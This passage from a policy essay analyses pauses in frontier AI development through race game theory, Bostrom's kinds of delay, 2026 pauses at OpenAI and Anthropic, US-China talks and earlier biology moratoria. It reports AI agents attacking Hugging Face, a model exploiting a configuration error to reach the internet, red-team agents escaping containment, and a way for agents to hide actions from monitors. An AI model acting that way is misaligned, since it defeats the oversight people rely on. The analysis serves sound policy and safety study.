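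That result assumes that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed, which is one of the cases Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider. If the monthly danger from new advances grew with the square of their speed, going through a stage twice as fast would double the total danger from its advances. Rapid progress could plausibly have this effect, because developers would have less time to test each model before using it to build the next. Gan accepts that, in that case, the catch-up after a pause could add risk.

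Governments could instead prevent the catch-up. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would restrict large collections of chips and research into better algorithms, so less of an overhang would build up. Gan's policy of learning first would let the chips accumulate but limit how companies used them after the pause. Development would resume at its original speed, and the extra computing power would go to safety research and customers. This would work only if the limit on capability research stayed in force once companies had several times more computing power than before and a strong incentive to use it.

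## Whether a delay can be carried out without adding danger

The timing models calculate the best launch date as though one planner could choose it. Bostrom points out that nobody has that control, and attempts to change the date can have side effects worse than a badly timed launch. A delay may therefore be desirable in principle even when every available way to achieve it is harmful.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company could launch a superintelligence now at a 20% risk of catastrophe, or spend a year on safety work and launch at a 15% risk. The delay would make people safer if every company waited, but a less careful rival might launch during that year at a 30% risk. If the chance of this is p, the total risk from waiting is 15% × (1 − p) + 30% × p, which is below 20% if p is less than one in three and above 20% if p is greater. The leader should therefore wait only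 if it is fairly sure that no rival will launch first.

### Why rivals race

Two rivals, A and B, may both race even though each would prefer that both slowed down. Suppose a safe AI is worth 100 points to a rival that gets it alone, or 50 points to each if they finish together. A rival that slows down alone gains nothing from a safe AI, and each rival loses 100 points in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. The table gives A's average result, then B's.

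| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 35, 35 | −30, 40 |
| A races | 40, −30 | −10, −10 |

Whatever B does, A gets a better result by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with −10, when they could have had 35. They would have done better even if nobody had built AI, which would have left them at zero.

The incentives change if a catastrophe is worse. Suppose each rival would lose 200 points in one. If B slows down, A gets 25 points by slowing down too and 10 by racing, but if B races, A still does better by racing. The two could then keep an agreement to slow down if each could check what the other was doing. If each would lose more than 300 points, A does better by slowing down even if B races, because a second racer adds ten percentage points of risk.

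### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *The Suicide Region*, where he models the decision to race and finds that it does not depend on how much damage a catastrophe would do. He wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI investment, when standard theory holds that investors facing great uncertainty should often wait to learn more.

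Tan's model has two states that care only about their average payoff. It uses these quantities:

- V is the value of a safe AGI, which changes unpredictably over time;
- I is the cost of building and launching it;
- π is the chance that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research;
- D is the loss that each state suffers in a catastrophe;
- S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second.

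The state that launches first gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I on average, and the other gets SπV − (1 − π)D. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Launching first is better than coming second when

V > I/[(1 − 2S)π]

but a launch has a positive expected payoff only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each state rushes to launch a system it expects will leave it worse off.

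Suppose that building the AI costs $1 trillion, a launch has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each state $100 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Racing then makes sense if a safe AI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, even though a launch is worthwhile in itself only if that value exceeds $26.25 trillion. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back can avoid the disaster, so the threat of greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive.

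The cancellation depends on Tan's strong assumption that if one developer holds back, its rival will launch at the same moment and with the same risk, so waiting makes nobody safer. In the payoff table above, slowing down lowers the risk, which is why it matters there how bad a catastrophe would be. Tan's assumption fits two developers who are nearly level and cannot see each other's progress. It fits less well when one has a clear lead, or when its restraint would persuade the other to wait.

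The race gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a state in the example thinks its own launch is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 78%, preventing the rival's launch is worth $2 trillion to it, twice what building the AI costs. It would therefore want to go first even if a safe AI were worth nothing. This reason gets stronger the more a state fears a catastrophe. Tan calls it the "saviour premium" and says that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all used it to justify competing.

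### What could change the payoffs

Tan would make the state or company that launches first pay for a catastrophe. His thresholds imply that in a winner-takes-all race, the liability has to equal the full social cost, so his formula, which gives zero, must be a mistake. In the example, the full cost is $100 trillion, which no company could pay, and after extinction nobody would be left to collect it. Tan suggests collecting money in advance through escrow accounts or catastrophe bonds. Liability seems more useful against smaller disasters, which a company could survive and pay for.

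He also suggests a treaty that shares the gains. If both sides received half, neither would have a reason to race. But a smaller share for the loser helps surprisingly little. In the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% before the suicide region disappeared. A state would also have to trust that a rival with overwhelming power would keep its promise to share.

Reliable monitoring helps while both sides are far from a launch, because a leader that knows its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Close to a launch, monitoring could add danger, because a state that sees its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system of its own.

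### Three kinds of delay

Bostrom distinguishes three ways to delay a launch. The delay lengths in the table are based on his remarks and on estimates of how far ahead the leaders are.

| Kind of delay | Likely length | How others could check it | Main ways it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | Weeks or months | Independent evaluators inside the company | A competitor catches up |
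| A government halts development in its own country | About a year before a foreign rival catches up | Domestic inspections and audits | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | Years or decades | Foreign inspectors at data centres and controls on chips | Secret projects, abuse of the enforcement powers, or a ban that never ends |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is obvious by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. The weakness of such a pause is that it would be short. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on a simulated cyberattack within about a month. In his scenario where safety work on a finished system begins very quickly,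 a one-month pause would lower a 50% risk only to about 45%, while a year would lower it to about 28%.

A government can stop all its companies at once, so whether it can delay safely depends mainly on the country's lead over its foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project guesses that a rival would need about a year to catch up with the United States. But a halt that exempts national security could do harm, because it would move AI work from civilian companies into military programmes. Bostrom expects those programmes to be more secretive and more interested in destructive uses. They could also make it easier for a small group to seize power, and their safety research might be worse.

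He thinks the origin of a halt affects how long it lasts. Officials who impose one for practical reasons can lift it more easily than politicians who impose one in response to a mass movement against superintelligence itself. A law that allows development once a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but lawmakers would struggle to define those standards precisely.

An international prohibition could also cover military projects, which would remove the problem of exemptions. But weak enforcement would leave AI development to the countries that ignored the ban, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Strict enforcement would stop research everywhere, and the authority responsible for it might become oppressive.

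A ban could also last forever without anyone choosing that outcome. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another moment. Delay could continue indefinitely even if everyone reasoned consistently, because people who are neither very old nor very ill may prefer to wait a few decades, and by then a new group of such people may be in charge. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, so the danger is greatest where a single authority controls the date.

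A more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle. It is easier to check that a data centre is idle than to check what a running one is doing. But shutting down data centres would interrupt services for customers, so governments would probably accept it only for a short time.

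### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work in stages under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which improves models through feedback, for the latest models it intended to release.

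The company cited both the attack itself and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that other research and training continued, as did customer products.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside estimates that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expects ongoing monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of a company's computing, and its computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, permanent monitoring would set the company back about seven weeks in total, the same as a single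 seven-week pause.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It covered training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that it lasted 11 days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

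Eleven days were enough to find and fix serious weaknesses in containment, but the pause gives little evidence about how long researchers would need to correct a model's goals. Outsiders also have to take OpenAI's word for some of the repairs. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

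Mynavi News reported in November that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay is longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined, but shorter than many estimates of how far ahead a leading developer is.

These pauses are a partial test of Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a disaster too small to threaten humanity, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop some work unilaterally. But the company had its own reasons to stop, since further break-ins could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and it lost only a few weeks. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot make safe enough, but nobody yet knows whether it would do so if a competitor were likely to take the lead.

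### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of enforcing repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. The four promises also do not limit how fast companies may develop AI.

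The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would hire an auditor by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors who learned to inspect how companies train AI could later help enforce a pause, but they would need wider powers than the accord gives them.

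Liability may matter more for the incentives that Tan describes. Baker Botts reports that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to harm caused by AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October.

The United States and China also agreed in September to begin a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides were due to meet by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) adds that the two presidents agreed on a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate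 attack by the other.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned that they would continue to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, a move that China's government opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

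The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

Export controls could give the United States more time to pause on its own by slowing China. But they also make an agreement harder to reach, because China would be asked to stop while American policy was keeping it behind. The two governments have so far agreed to exchange information and keep humans in control, which are much weaker commitments than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

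### Earlier moratoria in biology

Biologists have halted dangerous research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting genes from animal viruses. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

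Scientists appear to have observed the moratorium widely, although nobody inspected their laboratories. It also set research back only modestly. The main halt lasted seven months, and human insulin made by modified bacteria was on sale in the United States within eight years of Asilomar. Compliance became harder once scientists were competing for a valuable product. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were trying to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material.

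Nothing terrible happened when the work resumed, and some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to think the fears had been exaggerated. Bostrom worries that a pause that seems unnecessary in hindsight will make people less willing to pause again. But biologists did pause again in January 2012, when 39 influenza researchers stopped work on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days and resumed after about a year.

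In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when a new system for reviewing proposals replaced it. It affected about 20 projects, and NIH later allowed roughly half to continue. Coronavirus researchers complained that the pause also delayed protective research, because it held up work on mice in which they could test MERS vaccines.

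The government could enforce this pause by withholding money, but it had no such power over private or foreign laboratories. Officials and critics also still disagree over whether some of the bat coronavirus research that NIH funded in Wuhan during those years should have counted under the pause's definition. A rule against "dangerous" AI research would lead to similar disputes, especially where the same experiment can improve both safety and capability.

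AI companies have much more to lose from a pause than the biologists of 1974, most of whom worked at universities and were not competing for a prize that might give one of them lasting dominance. Private money pays for most frontier AI, so withholding research grants would hardly affect it. A finished model can be copied in minutes, whereas repeating a virus experiment took samples, equipment and skill. But training a frontier model is easier to control, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a few dishes of bacteria.

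The biologists at Asilomar could also make their work safer by using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory and reserving the strictest precautions for the most dangerous experiments. Most of them could accept these measures as a reason to end the moratorium. Containment can play a similar role for present AI systems, as it did in OpenAI's September pause, but there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would be safe. Governments that want a pause to end on time would therefore have to decide beforehand what evidence would justify ending it and who would judge that evidence.
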